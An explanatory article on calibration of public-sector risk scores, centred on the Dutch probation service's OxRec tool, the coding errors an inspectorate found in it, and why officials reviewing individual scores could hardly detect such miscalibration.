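# How officials can detect a miscalibrated risk score, and why reviewing its outputs may not reveal the defect

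## What a calibrated risk score is, and how a score goes wrong

A risk score is a number or category that a tool assigns to a person to indicate how likely a defined event is within a defined period. The event may be a new offence, a missed court date or harm to a child. Public bodies use these scores to help decide whom to release before trial, how closely to supervise a person on probation, or which family a social worker should visit first. Many of the tools are fairly simple formulas. An official enters a dozen or so facts about a person, and the software gives each fact a weight, adds the weights and converts the sum into a percentage, a label such as "medium", or both.

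Suppose a probation official opens a file and reads "35%, medium risk", where the risk is of a new conviction within two years. The person will either have a new conviction by then or not, so the 35% can only describe a group. It means that of every 100 people to whom the tool gives this score, about 35 will have a new conviction within two years.

Real printouts tend to contain more figures. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), a 2026 report by the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security on the probation service's tools, reproduces a specimen with four percentages and two labels. The fictitious person has a 36% risk of any new offence within two years, labelled "medium", and a 7% risk of a violent one, labelled "low". The one-year figures are 25% and 5%. Asking whether "the score" is right makes sense only once the event and the period are specified.

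### Calibration

The outcome, from here on, is whether the predicted event was on record for that person within the period. A score is calibrated when stated risk and observed frequency agree. The Inspectorate explains it with 100 people who each have a predicted risk of 20%: about 20 of them should reoffend, and if only 10 do, the tool has overestimated the risk for that group. In notation:

P(outcome | score = s) = s

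A risk score is calibrated if, for every score the tool gives, the share of people with that score who have the outcome equals the score. Miscalibration is a systematic gap between scores and actual outcome rates, whether overall, at some score levels or in some groups. Differences due to chance don't count, such as 18 or 23 outcomes among 100 people who each have a score of 20%.

*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019), a paper on medical prediction, ranks versions of calibration from weakest to strongest. The weakest, mean calibration, requires only that the average predicted risk match the overall rate of the event, so a tool can pass while its low scores are too low and its high scores too high. The formula above corresponds to what the paper calls moderate calibration. The strongest version, which the paper calls utopian, requires the risk to be right for every possible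 combination of characteristics. If half the people who score 35% belong to a group that reoffends at 25% and the other half to a group that reoffends at 45%, the score as a whole is still calibrated, but it is off by ten points for everyone who has it, including the person in the official's file.

Calibration alone is also easy to achieve. The base rate is the share of a population that has the outcome. *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation* (Fazel, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) reports that among people released from Dutch prisons in 2011 and 2012, the base rate for any new offence within two years was 44%. A tool that gave every one of those people a score of 44% would have been calibrated for that population but useless for telling who was more likely to reoffend.

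### Discrimination

Such a tool lacks discrimination, which in statistics means the ability to rank people who have the outcome above people who do not. The statistical term has nothing to do with unequal treatment. The usual measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with a tie counting as half. Random scoring gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. The Inspectorate follows a common convention in which 0.6 to 0.7 is "limited" and 0.7 to 0.8 is "reasonable".

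The AUC cannot detect a wrong level of risk, as a small example shows. Ten people are scored, and two of them go on to reoffend. Those two had scores of 40% and 20%. The other eight had 30%, 30%, 20%, 20%, 10%, 10%, 10% and 10%. The scores add up to two expected reoffenders, which matches the number who reoffended. To calculate the AUC, each reoffender is paired with each non-reoffender, which makes 16 pairs. A pair counts as one if the reoffender scored higher and as half if the two tied. The person at 40% scored higher than all eight non-reoffenders, which counts as eight. The person at 20% scored higher than four and tied with two, which counts as five. The AUC is 13/16, or 0.81. If every score were doubled, the tool would predict four reoffenders instead of two, and the file of a person at 20% would read 40%. The AUC would still be 13/16, because the order of the scores would be the same.

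Van Calster and colleagues describe a study that tested two British formulas for predicting the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease on the records of two million patients. QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated and had an AUC of 0.771. NICE Framingham had a slightly better AUC, 0.776, but overestimated risk. If doctors had offered treatment to everyone with a predicted risk above 20%, they would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 using QRISK2-2011 and 206 using NICE Framingham. Choosing the formula with the higher AUC would therefore have led doctors to offer treatment to nearly twice as many men, based on risks that were too high.

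People choosing a reoffending tool from the published evidence often have little but the AUC to go on. Beaudry, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England*, complain that the few studies that test such tools in new settings commonly report only the AUC. For example, they found only discrimination measures in print for OASys, which probation officers in England and Wales use routinely. They are not neutral, since their paper tests a different tool, but Van Calster and colleagues report the same imbalance from systematic reviews in medicine.

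### What the word "medium" leaves out

Officials often work from the label. A label covers a range, so 31% and 49% can both come out as "medium", and a person's number can be wrong by many points without the word changing. The range also depends on the tool. Two tools in use at the Dutch probation service make the point. OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, applies to suspects and offenders generally. Static-99R is a ten-question points scale for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. The Inspectorate gives the ranges behind their labels:

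| Tool and event | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| OxRec, any new offence | below 30% | 30% to 50% | above 50% |
| OxRec, violent offence | below 10% | 10% to 30% | above 30% |
| Static-99R, sexual offence | below 7.8% | 7.8% to 19.6%, in two steps | from 19.6% |

A risk of 25% is low in the first row, medium in the second and high in the third. It is reasonable for the cut-offs to differ, since most people would want to act on a smaller chance of rape than of shoplifting. But someone reading the file may not know the cut-offs. Dutch probation staff who fill in Static-99R, for example, see the points and the category but no percentage.

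A risk label such as "high" does not have to stand for a fixed percentage. The US Bureau of Justice Assistance, in *What is risk assessment*, considers it practical to take resources into account when sorting people into risk groups, because labeling far more people "high risk" than an agency can supervise does not help anyone set priorities. On that approach, "high" could mean the hundred people for whom there is room on the intensive caseload. The Dutch data of Fazel and colleagues showed the reverse problem, with so few people on probation above the predicted risk threshold for "high" that the threshold was of no use for them. Hanson, Bourgon and colleagues (2017), in *A Five-Level Risk and Needs System*, tried to give American corrections agencies a common vocabulary for risk levels. Hogan (2020), in *Critical considerations in the development and interpretation of common risk language*,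 agreed that existing practice was inconsistent but questioned how well the five levels suit the various uses of risk assessment.

A label such as "medium" can't be checked for calibration until someone finds the percentage behind it, because the label alone makes no prediction to compare with a count of outcomes. This step can remain undone for a long time, as it has with Static-99R. Researchers tested the tool on Dutch offenders and found that it ranked them reasonably well, with an AUC of 0.74, but they did not examine calibration. As the Inspectorate observes, it is therefore unknown whether a man with six points belongs in the "high" category or in the one below.

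### Four sources of miscalibration

A tool can be miscalibrated from the start, typically because its developers fitted too many predictors to too few cases, which makes high scores too high and low scores too low. The four sources of miscalibration below can affect even a carefully built tool.

In an **implementation error**, the software computes something other than the specified formula. If a programmer mistypes the weight for one characteristic, everyone with that characteristic gets a wrong score, and nothing on the screen shows the mistake. The Dutch version of OxRec contained errors of this kind from its introduction in 2018.

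**A different population.** In formulas like OxRec's, the weights rank people, and a separate baseline sets the general level of risk. The baseline comes from the population on which the developers built the tool and tends to fit other populations poorly. Oxford researchers built OxRec on the records of Swedish prisoners, 59% of whom committed a new offence within two years and 21% a violent one. Fazel and colleagues found rates of 44% and 16% among Dutch prisoners, and still lower rates among Dutch people on probation. The Swedish formula therefore predicted far more reoffending than took place. Its ranking was less affected, with an AUC for violent offences of 0.68, compared with 0.76 in a Swedish test sample. The researchers reset the baseline and rescaled the weighted sum as a whole, without changing the relative weights, and the predictions then matched outcomes adequately.

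A score can become miscalibrated when the population or its treatment changes. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of fertility treatment. European clinics began to transfer fewer embryos at once and to freeze more of them, so a formula fitted to the older practice may misstate the chance of a birth under the new one. A change in policing or drug treatment would presumably affect a reoffending score in the same way. One remedy is to re-estimate the score periodically, as is done with the STS models, a family of established risk scores for heart surgery, according to the review *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*.

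**A score can go wrong when the recorded outcome differs from the event of interest.** Agencies record arrests, charges and convictions rather than reoffending itself, and developers fit a tool's percentages to one of these. Beaudry and colleagues tested OxRec on 1,770 people released from prison into one English police area. The tool's Swedish developers had counted convictions for violence, but the English data also included police suspicions. Within two years, 43% of the English group had the recorded outcome, compared with 21% of the Swedish group, and the actual risk was two to three times what the formula predicted. Beaudry and colleagues attribute this mainly to the wider definition, because official reoffending statistics in the two countries are similar. That is plausible, but the English group also differed in employment and previous violence, and its records had no data on education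 or income.

The same published formula overestimated risk in the Netherlands and underestimated it in England. In both countries it ranked people by risk about as well as such tools usually do.

### Verification and validation

Two kinds of check correspond to these defects, and people easily confuse them because their names are similar. Verification is checking that the software computes the specified formula. It requires the formula, the software and some test cases, but no outcomes, so an agency can do it before scoring anyone. *Towards a More Evidence-Based Risk Assessment*, an article defending OxRec, stresses that the tool's developers have published the formula and all the weights. If a vendor keeps the formula secret, outsiders can't verify the software.

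Validation means checking the scores against outcomes in the population where the tool is used. Validating a two-year prediction requires scores that are at least two years old and a record of what has happened to those people since. The Inspectorate recommends validating the tools periodically, in a way that fits how the service actually uses them. It separately recommends verifying the software and repeating the verification after every change.

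Neither check can replace the other. Verification finds only implementation errors, so software that reproduces a Swedish formula exactly will pass, however badly the formula fits Dutch probationers. Validation can reveal a gap from any of the first three sources, but it does not identify the cause, and a typing error may look the same as a fall in the base rate. Validation can miss the fourth source entirely. If the developers fitted a score to arrests and the agency validates it against arrests, the predictions may match the arrest data even though both misstate how often people offend.

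The agency that employs an official is better placed than she is to check scores against outcomes. When she decides a case, she has one person's score and file. She can talk to the person, notice that an entry is out of date, and depart from the score. But she may never hear whether the people she assessed two years ago have reoffended, and the Inspectorate notes that Dutch probation workers often do not know. The agency has everyone's scores and can obtain the outcomes. For the Dutch validation, Fazel and colleagues combined data from the probation service's assessment database, the justice ministry's research centre and the national statistics office to follow more than 15,000 people for two years, which no caseworker could do from her own files.

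The official with the 35% file works in an invented office, with figures chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. The office scores 1,000 people a year on their risk of a new conviction within two years. Its tool gives only four scores: 400 people get 10%, 300 get 20%, 200 get 35% and 100 get 55%. Each official sees a share of the files, but the office keeps all 1,000 scores and can ask the courts two years later who had a new conviction.

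## A Dutch probation score that was computed wrongly from its introduction

The Dutch probation service consists of three organisations. One of their main tasks is to advise prosecutors and courts on how likely suspects and convicted people are to reoffend, and which conditions, such as treatment or a ban on entering an area, would lower the risk. In 2023 and 2024, staff ran the risk-scoring tool OxRec a little over 43,500 times a year. The software had contained three errors since the service introduced it in 2018, and nobody at the service had found them. The Inspectorate of Justice and Security found them in 2025 during its first investigation into algorithms, which it reported in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*.

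### What the service took over from Sweden

A Dutch probation worker enters thirteen facts into OxRec: sex, age, length of detention, whether the current offence is violent, any earlier conviction for violence, marital status, education, employment, income, a neighbourhood score, alcohol misuse, drug misuse and mental health problems. OxRec then gives four percentages, which are the risks of any new offence and of a violent one, each within one year and within two. The formula for violent offences subtracts 1.364 from the weighted sum if the person is a woman and adds 0.4117 if the person misuses drugs.

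The weights come from a Swedish study, *The prediction of violent reoffending on release from prison* (Fazel, Chang and colleagues, 2016), which used national registers to follow 47,326 people who left prison between 2001 and 2009. The researchers derived the weights from 37,100 of these people and tested them on the other 10,226. They intended the tool for use at release, largely to identify people who might benefit from addiction treatment. They had not tested it on people already living in the community, and they warned that it would probably lose accuracy the more a prison population differed from the Swedish one. They also wrote that it could not justify preventive detention.

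The Dutch service wanted to score suspects and people on community sentences as well as prisoners, and it asked the developers to validate the tool on Dutch data first. Fazel and colleagues had records from 2011 and 2012 on 9,072 people released from prison and 6,329 people on probation ("non-prisoners"). Because the non-prisoners reoffended less, the researchers recalibrated the formula separately for each group by resetting the baseline and multiplying the weighted sum by a single factor. They kept the individual weights, which they planned to re-estimate only as a last resort. The service then had one formula for prisoners and another for everyone else. The recalibration corrected the overprediction, but having two formulas made the worst of the later software errors possible.

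The Inspectorate criticizes the method as well as the software. Eleven of the thirteen inputs are defined differently in the Netherlands than in the Swedish data used to estimate the weights. In the Swedish data, a person had a job if he did paid work for at least four hours a month, but the Dutch service also counts volunteering and looking after children. A weight estimated under one definition may not suit another, and the developers thought the changed definitions might have contributed to the tool ranking people less well in the Netherlands.

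Two inputs are missing entirely from the Dutch version. The service removed migration background because the Dutch constitution forbids distinctions by ethnicity. The developers instead gave every person 30.75% of the weight for a migrant, since 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had been migrants. The Dutch records did not contain the other input, severe mental illness such as psychosis, so the formula treats everyone as free of it.

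Fazel and colleagues explain that this shortcut does little harm in a validation study, because it adds the same constant to everyone's sum and resetting the baseline absorbs that constant. But when a probation worker scores one person, she cannot enter a psychosis even if the file documents it extensively, and that person's risk comes out too low. The published formulas mark this omission only for violent offences, so it presumably affects only that prediction. According to the Inspectorate, the developers should have re-estimated all the weights without the two inputs, because the weights depend on one another.

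### Three errors in the code

In the worst error, the software swapped two formulas, applying the prisoner formula to people who had not been detained and the non-prisoner formula to people who had.

The software also counted anyone detained for less than six months as not detained. This error alone would have given those people the wrong formula, but the swap cancelled it out, so they got the right one.

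The remaining error was in the weight for drug misuse in the prediction of any new offence. The published weight is 0.571, but the software used 0.512, so people who misused drugs scored somewhat too low.

The formulas that Fazel and colleagues published are enough to work out what this did to a person's score. For any new offence within two years, they have the form

risk = 1 − S^exp(k × (B − 0.0392))

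where B is the sum of the person's weights and 0.0392 comes from the fraction of the migration weight that everyone gets. S is, near enough, the share of people with a B of zero who do not reoffend within two years, and k is the single factor from the recalibration. For prisoners S is 0.4450 and k is 0.8604. For non-prisoners S is 0.5612 and k is 0.7741.

For a man who misuses drugs, has not been detained, and has other weights that add up to −0.571, the drug weight brings B to zero. The exponent is then exp(0.7741 × −0.0392), or 0.970. Raising 0.5612 to that power gives 0.571, so his risk is 1 − 0.571, or 42.9%, which is labelled "medium".

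The faulty software gave his drug misuse a weight of only 0.512, which makes B −0.059, and then used the prisoners' numbers. The exponent becomes exp(0.8604 × −0.0982), or 0.919. Raising 0.4450 to that power gives 0.475, so his risk is 52.5%, which is labelled "high". The swap alone would have given him 54.3%, so the wrong drug weight happened to offset the swap's effect by nearly two points.

Here is the same man with different amounts of time in detention. The prisoner formula also has a weight for length of detention, which the example sets to zero to keep the comparison simple.

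| Time in detention | Intended score | Score from the faulty software |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9%, medium | 52.5%, high |
| Three months | 54.3%, high | 52.5%, high |
| One year | 54.3%, high | 41.5%, medium |

After three months in detention, the swap and the six-month rule cancel out, leaving only the error in the drug weight. After a year, the swap and the drug weight both lower the man's score, to eleven points below what it would have been if he had never been detained.

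Even a fairly average person on probation would have gone from "low" to "medium". With a B of −0.7, the non-prisoner formula gives 27.8%, almost exactly the rate at which the non-prisoners in the Dutch validation reoffended, while the prisoner formula gives 34.9%.

### How the Inspectorate found the errors

According to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, the investigation arose from older concerns about discriminatory inputs, which preliminary research had turned up, and not from a strange score. In 2020 professor Gijs van Dijck had argued in a Dutch law journal that the neighbourhood score could act as a stand-in for ethnicity. The probation service replied that ethnicity was not one of the tool's inputs, and the responsible minister told parliament much the same. OxRec's formula had already been published, but the public controversy was about which inputs it should use. Nobody seems to have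 asked whether the software calculated the score correctly.

The Inspectorate read the source code and the functional design, interviewed the IT staff, and compared the code with the developers' two papers. Finding the wrong drug weight this way only requires looking up one number. The version control system, which records every change to the code, showed that the errors had been there from the start. This verification required no case files. The same check of the service's three tools for sexual offences found no errors in their individual scores, but the software did not calculate the combined score that the manuals prescribe.

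The Dutch validation could not have caught any of this, because it tested the OxRec formula and not the program that produced the service's scores. Fazel and colleagues calculated the risks themselves, with a statistics package, from records that were several years old. When the service later said that OxRec had been validated on Dutch offenders, that was true only of the formula.

### How large the errors were

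To measure the effect, the Inspectorate generated every possible combination of inputs, more than 2.9 million in total. It calculated the risk for each combination twice, once as the developers intended and once as the service's software did, with the two inputs missing.

| | Any new offence | Violent offence |
|---|---|---|
| Same category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
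| Risk understated | 75% | 58% |
| Average understatement | 4.9 points | 1 point |
| Average overstatement | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |

The largest errors exceeded 15 points for any new offence and reached about 5 points for violence. The errors for violence were smaller because its two formulas are more alike, so swapping them changes the score less. For violence, the baseline risks (1 − S) are 21.9% for prisoners and 18.3% for non-prisoners, compared with 55.5% and 43.9% for any new offence.

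These are percentages of combinations of characteristics, and each combination counts once, however many people fit it. A highly paid married woman with an earlier conviction for violence and two years in detention counts as much as an unemployed single man with a short sentence, though the service presumably sees many more of the latter. The Inspectorate's summary is easy to misread because it says that OxRec would have reached another category in about 21% of "cases". The simulation provides no basis for multiplying 43,500 scores by 21% to conclude that roughly 9,000 categories a year were wrong.

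The weighting matters most for the direction of the errors. The Inspectorate concludes that the correct score would usually have been higher. But the swap understates risk only for people who were detained for six months or more, a group that covers three of the four detention lengths on the form. In the records that Fazel and colleagues used, only 13% of people (1,962 of 15,401) were in that group. The non-prisoners, whose risk the swap overstates, made up 41%. Most of the rest had served less than six months and would have got the right formula by accident. On that mix of people, the swap would have raised about three scores for every one it lowered. The present caseload includes suspects and will not match the records of 2011 and 2012, but it would have to be very different for long detentions to dominate. So the large errors may well have mostly overstated people's risk, although the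 simulation gives the opposite impression.

Struijs and Van Bruggen (2026) still treated the percentages as shares of people, referring to "cases" in *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris*, a written exchange between a member of parliament and the state secretary for justice. Struijs, the member of parliament, put the figure at about a quarter and asked how many perpetrators of serious violence had been back on the streets early because of the tool. Van Bruggen corrected the figure to 21% for any new offence and 6% for violence, but he did not correct the word "cases". Neither percentage shows how many perpetrators were back on the streets early because of the tool.

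The simulation's benchmark is the intended formula, including migration background and severe mental illness, which is why the Inspectorate can write that the percentage was never right. The benchmark gives a person the whole migration weight or none of it, while the Dutch version gives everyone 30.75% of it, so the two can never match exactly. Even without programming errors, the software would have given the man without detention 42.9%, whereas the benchmark is 43.9% if he has no migration background and 40.7% if he has one. The simulation's results therefore combine the programming errors with a gap of a point or two that the service accepted for constitutional reasons, and the Inspectorate gives no separate figure for the errors. Van Bruggen's answer attributes the whole 21% to faults in the implementation.

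The benchmark also contains no data on whether people reoffended. A "correct" category in the table is the one that the formula would have produced, and the formula had its own weaknesses: Swedish weights, altered definitions and a baseline from 2011 and 2012. If reoffending among people on probation has risen since then, the inflated scores of non-prisoners might, by chance, have been more accurate than the intended ones. The simulation results don't rule this out. The Inspectorate did not examine whether the scores that the service gave people from 2018 onwards were too high or too low compared with what those people went on to do.

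### The people who reviewed the scores

A probation worker saw each of these scores and was free to disagree with it. She first collects information on nine areas of the person's life, such as housing, money, addiction and attitude. The OxRec score appears on her screen last, and the software immediately prompts her for her own final judgment of the risk. It automatically adds the percentage and the label to the advice report, and she has to give reasons if she departs from them.

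The worker doesn't see the weights, so she can't tell which answers produced a high score. The Inspectorate contrasts this with the sexual-offence tools, where staff at least see how many points each question contributed. It also finds that staff learn too little about how OxRec works to judge which people it is less reliable for.

A training podcast told probation staff that OxRec is reliable and that their own judgment without it is about as good as tossing a coin. This was harsh on the staff and overstated the reliability of a tool whose ranking of Dutch offenders the Inspectorate classes as "limited". The podcast also discussed what to do when OxRec rates an offender "low" and the worker thinks "medium". The worker could check whether the percentage was only a point or two short of "medium" and adjust her professional judgment accordingly. In the simulation, the average error for any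 new offence was around five points, so staff were learning to read meaning into differences much smaller than the software's errors.

The service gave the score so much authority because it saw OxRec as a way to give workers the feedback they otherwise lack and to keep gut feeling in check. In another parliamentary exchange, Coenradie and Van Bruggen (2026), *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris*, the state secretary passes on the service's description of the tools as an aid that decides nothing and works as a kind of mirror for the professional. The score is therefore meant to correct the worker. She can override it for one person, but considering whether the tool itself might be wrong is not part of the training or the procedure that the Inspectorate describes.

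In 2023 and 2024, the workers' final judgment matched the OxRec category 78% of the time, compared with 82.1% for the sexual-offence tools. The 78% figure doesn't prove that workers simply adopted the score, and the Inspectorate itself says that nobody can establish what they would have concluded without it. The workers' judgments and the formula are based on much the same facts, so they would agree fairly often even if the workers never saw the score.

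Other evidence suggests that the score did influence workers' judgments. Researchers at the VU university in Amsterdam found that the OxRec score and the person's criminal history were the factors most strongly associated with the workers' final judgments. For violent reoffending, OxRec was the strongest factor, though the researchers did not consider it decisive. Five probation workers told the Inspectorate in interviews that the score counted as much as their own estimate, saved them some thinking, and could settle the judgment when they were in doubt. Some added that they still had to justify their estimate in full and could depart from OxRec.

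Probation workers departed from the score in 22% of assessments, or roughly 9,500 a year. The Inspectorate reports only the overall rate of agreement, which doesn't show whether those departures involved the people with wrong scores. If workers had sensed the errors, they should have gone below the score unusually often for people who had not been detained, and above it unusually often for people with long detentions. The service could look for that pattern because it has both the scores and the final judgments.

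The Inspectorate also found 97 published court rulings that mention an OxRec estimate. All of the estimates were of the risk of any new offence, where the errors were larger. Most of the rulings gave only the risk category.

### Why nobody noticed

The Inspectorate found that the service did not have enough software tests to catch a wrong implementation. The service had not validated OxRec again after its introduction, although Fazel and colleagues had described a follow-up study with better-matched definitions as under way in 2019. No single person or body was responsible for the tool. Knowledge of algorithms was scattered across three organisations, people gave advice about the tools ad hoc, and the organisations' directors took the decisions. These findings about documents, code and job descriptions explain quite well why the organisation had no occasion to find the errors, though they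 are only part of the explanation.

The Inspectorate infers a risk of automation bias, which is the habit of trusting a computer's answer too readily, and of anchoring, which is the tendency to keep one's own estimate close to the first number one sees. It bases this on the order of the screens, the training material and the five interviews. These are reasonable grounds for concern, and the Inspectorate describes the problem only as a risk. But it did not compare workers' judgments before and after they saw a score, or show anyone a score known to be wrong. Its evidence therefore doesn't establish whether a worker with neither bias would have been any more likely to notice the error from the same files.

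The effect on people's lives is also unknown, and will probably stay so. The Inspectorate did not study how the scores affected advice or sentences. Van Bruggen said there were no known cases of people who demonstrably received an unjustly heavier punishment because of the tools, according to Coenradie and Van Bruggen. That is weak reassurance, because on the same day he told Struijs that it is impossible to establish afterwards whether the errors led workers to different advice. He wrote that all advice rests on a human judgment that nobody can now reconstruct. The scores are easier to recover. The Inspectorate remarks that the service could have re-estimated the weights with the data it had gathered since 2018, which suggests that the workers' original entries still exist. Running both versions of the formula on those entries would show how many people got the wrong category, and whether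 it was too high or too low.

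## What an official can infer from the scores and cases they see

Even a Dutch probation worker who distrusted every OxRec score would have had trouble finding the errors, because the information an official sees when deciding a case is usually as consistent with a badly calibrated score as with a well-calibrated one.

### Two offices with the same files

Two versions of the invented office could see the same 1,000 people over a year, with the same files and the same scores from the tool. In the first version the scores are calibrated, so 60 of the 300 people with a score of 20% have a new conviction within two years. In the second, everyone's risk is half of what the tool states, so only 30 of the 300 have one, perhaps because a good treatment programme opened nearby or the police solve fewer crimes. On the day she decides a case, an official has the same score, file and conversation to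 go on in either office. The difference appears only later, in the number of new convictions.

An official may still learn from the file that a man stopped drinking a year ago and that the tool is using an old entry. But the file can't show how often people with similar files reoffend, and calibration depends on that frequency.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a more general version of this for machine-learning systems in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. In their setting, an analyst knows everything about an earlier population, including its outcomes, and knows the facts about everyone in the present one but not their outcomes. She still can't work out how accurate the system now is without assuming something about how the two populations differ, because the link between facts and outcomes may have changed in any way. The proof concerns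 accuracy, the share of correct classifications, but calibration depends on the same unknown link.

An example shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose that 200 of last year's 1,000 people reoffended. Half of those 200 misused drugs, as did a quarter of the other 800. Of the 300 drug misusers, then, 100 reoffended. A calibrated tool based only on drug misuse would give them a 33% risk of reoffending and everyone else 14%. This year the files show 325 drug misusers.

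Two explanations fit this year's files exactly. One is that more people who misuse drugs came in, but reoffending rates are unchanged both for them and for people who don't misuse drugs. In that case, about 205 people will reoffend, and the scores are still right. The other is that more future reoffenders came in, while half of future reoffenders and a quarter of everyone else still misuse drugs. In that case, 300 people will reoffend, and the scores should be 46% for people who misuse drugs and 22% for those who don't.

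*Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to estimate calibration error without new outcomes, but it requires the second explanation to be true. An agency with good records of past outcomes might have grounds for assuming that. An official can't test the assumption against her own files, because they look the same whether or not it is true.

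Monitoring software has the same limit. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) altered a dataset of about 590,000 card transactions to see which changes a monitor could detect without knowing which payments were fraudulent. The monitor detected changes to the payments' recorded characteristics, but it detected nothing when only the link between those characteristics and fraud changed. Solozobov also describes a popular method of estimating a tool's performance from its scores as circular, because the method assumes that the scores are calibrated. The method would give the same result for both invented offices.

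### Why the scores look sensible anyway

An official without outcome data can still compare people. She may notice that a man with five convictions scores higher than a first offender, and that a woman with a job and a flat scores lower than a man who has neither. In the second office, all these comparisons are correct. The tool's scores there are 10%, 20%, 35% and 55%, and the true risks are 5%, 10%, 17.5% and 27.5%, so whoever has the higher score also has the higher risk. The same is true of any distortion that keeps the scores in order.

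The Dutch formula swap was partly a distortion of this kind. It raised the score of everyone who had spent no time in detention, but kept them in the same order because both formulas turn a larger sum of weights into a higher risk.

An official can notice that every score is too high only if she has her own sense of what the percentage ought to be, and people seem to have only a loose one. In *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, Slovic and Monahan asked 191 adults, mostly students, to read 32 short descriptions of people with a mental illness and judge the probability that each person would harm someone within three years. One group answered on a scale from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. The other group's scale had extra options at the low end, such as 1 in 1,000 and 2%, and stopped at "greater than 40%". The average answer was 44% in the first group and 12% in the second, yet the two groups'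 ratings of the cases had a correlation of 0.95.

The percentage at which a typical participant began to call someone dangerous also moved, from 60% to 20%. Both points were about 60% of the way up their scales, as if participants had responded more to the position on the page than to the number printed there. Forensic clinicians gave similar results in a second study. The participants were making their own estimates, not reviewing a tool's scores, so the evidence is indirect. Still, it suggests that an official who finds 20% about right for someone might have found 10% about right too.

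### What one person's outcome shows

Suppose the official does hear what happened to the people she assessed. A man with a score of 20% goes two years without a new conviction. If the score is right, 80 of every 100 such people do the same, and if the true risk is 10%, 90 of every 100 do. His outcome therefore favours the lower figure by a ratio of only 9 to 8. If the official had thought there was a 10% chance that the true risk was 10%, she should now raise that chance to 11%.

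If he does reoffend, her suspicion that the score is too high should fall from 10% to about 5%, because a reoffence is twice as likely at a true risk of 20% as at 10%. She may still feel that the tool has failed, since it rated him a fairly low risk.

An official who judges a tool by how often it seems to get people wrong will find many apparent errors even when the scores are correct. In the first office, where every score is calibrated, 225 of the 1,000 people reoffend, and 100 of those 225 had a score of only 10% or 20%. Of the 100 people at 55%, 45 do not reoffend. Van Dalen (2026), in *Risk prediction for individual patients*, simulated risk scores that were correct by construction and found an AUC of only 0.67 when the risks followed a bell curve.

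### Twenty cases and a hundred cases

Counting outcomes works better than judging them one at a time. If n people each have a risk p, and one person's outcome doesn't affect another's, the number who reoffend follows the binomial distribution. The probability that exactly k of them reoffend is

P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n.

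Say the official has followed 20 people with a score of 20%, so she expects four of them to reoffend. In the second office the true risk is 10%, so an average of two would reoffend. She decides to raise an alarm if no more than one person reoffends.

If the 20% score is right, the probability that none of the 20 people reoffends is 0.8^20, or 1.2%, and the probability that exactly one does is 20 × 0.2 × 0.8^19, or 5.8%, so her rule gives a false alarm 7% of the time. If the true risk is 10%, half of what the tool reports, the two probabilities are 12.2% and 27.0%, so she catches the fault 39% of the time and misses it about 61% of the time.

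The table shows what happens if she changes the rule or follows more people.

| People followed | Alarm if this many reoffend | False alarm (true risk 20%) | Fault caught (true risk 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 1% | 12% |
| 20 | 1 or fewer | 7% | 39% |
| 20 | 2 or fewer | 21% | 68% |
| 100 | 13 or fewer | 5% | 88% |

With 20 cases, she can catch more faults only by accepting more false alarms, but with 100 she does much better on both. A typical result from the larger group should also change her mind more. If the true risk is 10%, the most likely count among 20 people is two, which should raise an initial suspicion of 10% to only 19%. Among 100 people, the most likely count is ten, which should raise the same suspicion to 81%.

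An official who relies on her own cases needs years to check 100 people with the same score. If ten officials share the invented office's files equally, each sees 100 people a year, 30 of them with a score of 20%. An official needs eight months to assess 20 such people and three years and four months to assess 100. She then has to wait two years for the last person's outcome, so she can't complete a 100-case check until five years and four months after she starts. The office as a whole assesses 100 such people in four months and could complete the same check three years sooner. Real caseloads vary, but an official whose tool gives dozens of different percentages, as OxRec does, will have fewer people at each percentage.

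The officials could each report alarms based on their own 20 cases to a manager instead of pooling their counts, but the manager would have trouble interpreting the reports. If the scores are right, there is still about an even chance that at least one of the ten officials raises an alarm. If the true risk is 10%, about four will raise one on average.

These error rates also hold only if each official chooses the number of cases in advance and counts once. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) warns that someone who tests calibration every day at the usual 5% threshold will almost certainly get false alarms within a year, even if nothing has changed. An official who recounts after every new case has a milder form of the same problem.

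### Late, incomplete and memorable outcomes

The discussion so far assumes that the official learns every outcome as soon as the two years are up. In practice she may learn an outcome later or not at all, and she may remember some cases much better than others.

Any delay in the outcomes delays detection by at least as much. *What Changed?* (2026) reports tests of a monitor that needed 1,300 cases to detect a change in the link between facts and outcomes. It needed 2,300 when the outcomes arrived 1,000 cases late, and 3,300 when they arrived 2,000 cases late. The invented office scores 2,000 people before the first two-year period ends. Officials may notice sooner if the scores are too low, since a reoffence can come to light in the third month. If the scores are too high, fewer people reoffend than predicted, but officials can't count anyone as a non-reoffender until the period ends.

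The courts, not the probation office, record new convictions. If an official hears about only half of them, she will see a 10% reconviction rate in a calibrated 20% band, the same rate she would see if the true risk were 10% and she heard about every conviction.

Research on expertise gives little reason to think that experience makes up for poor feedback. Daniel Kahneman studied errors of intuition and Gary Klein studied experts whose intuition works, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* they agree on when to trust it. The situation must offer reliable cues, and the person needs long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Fire commanders and intensive-care nurses often have both. Professionals who make long-term judgments get feedback that is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". The paper also cites a list of occupations in which experienced people performed poorly, including court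 judges and clinical psychologists.

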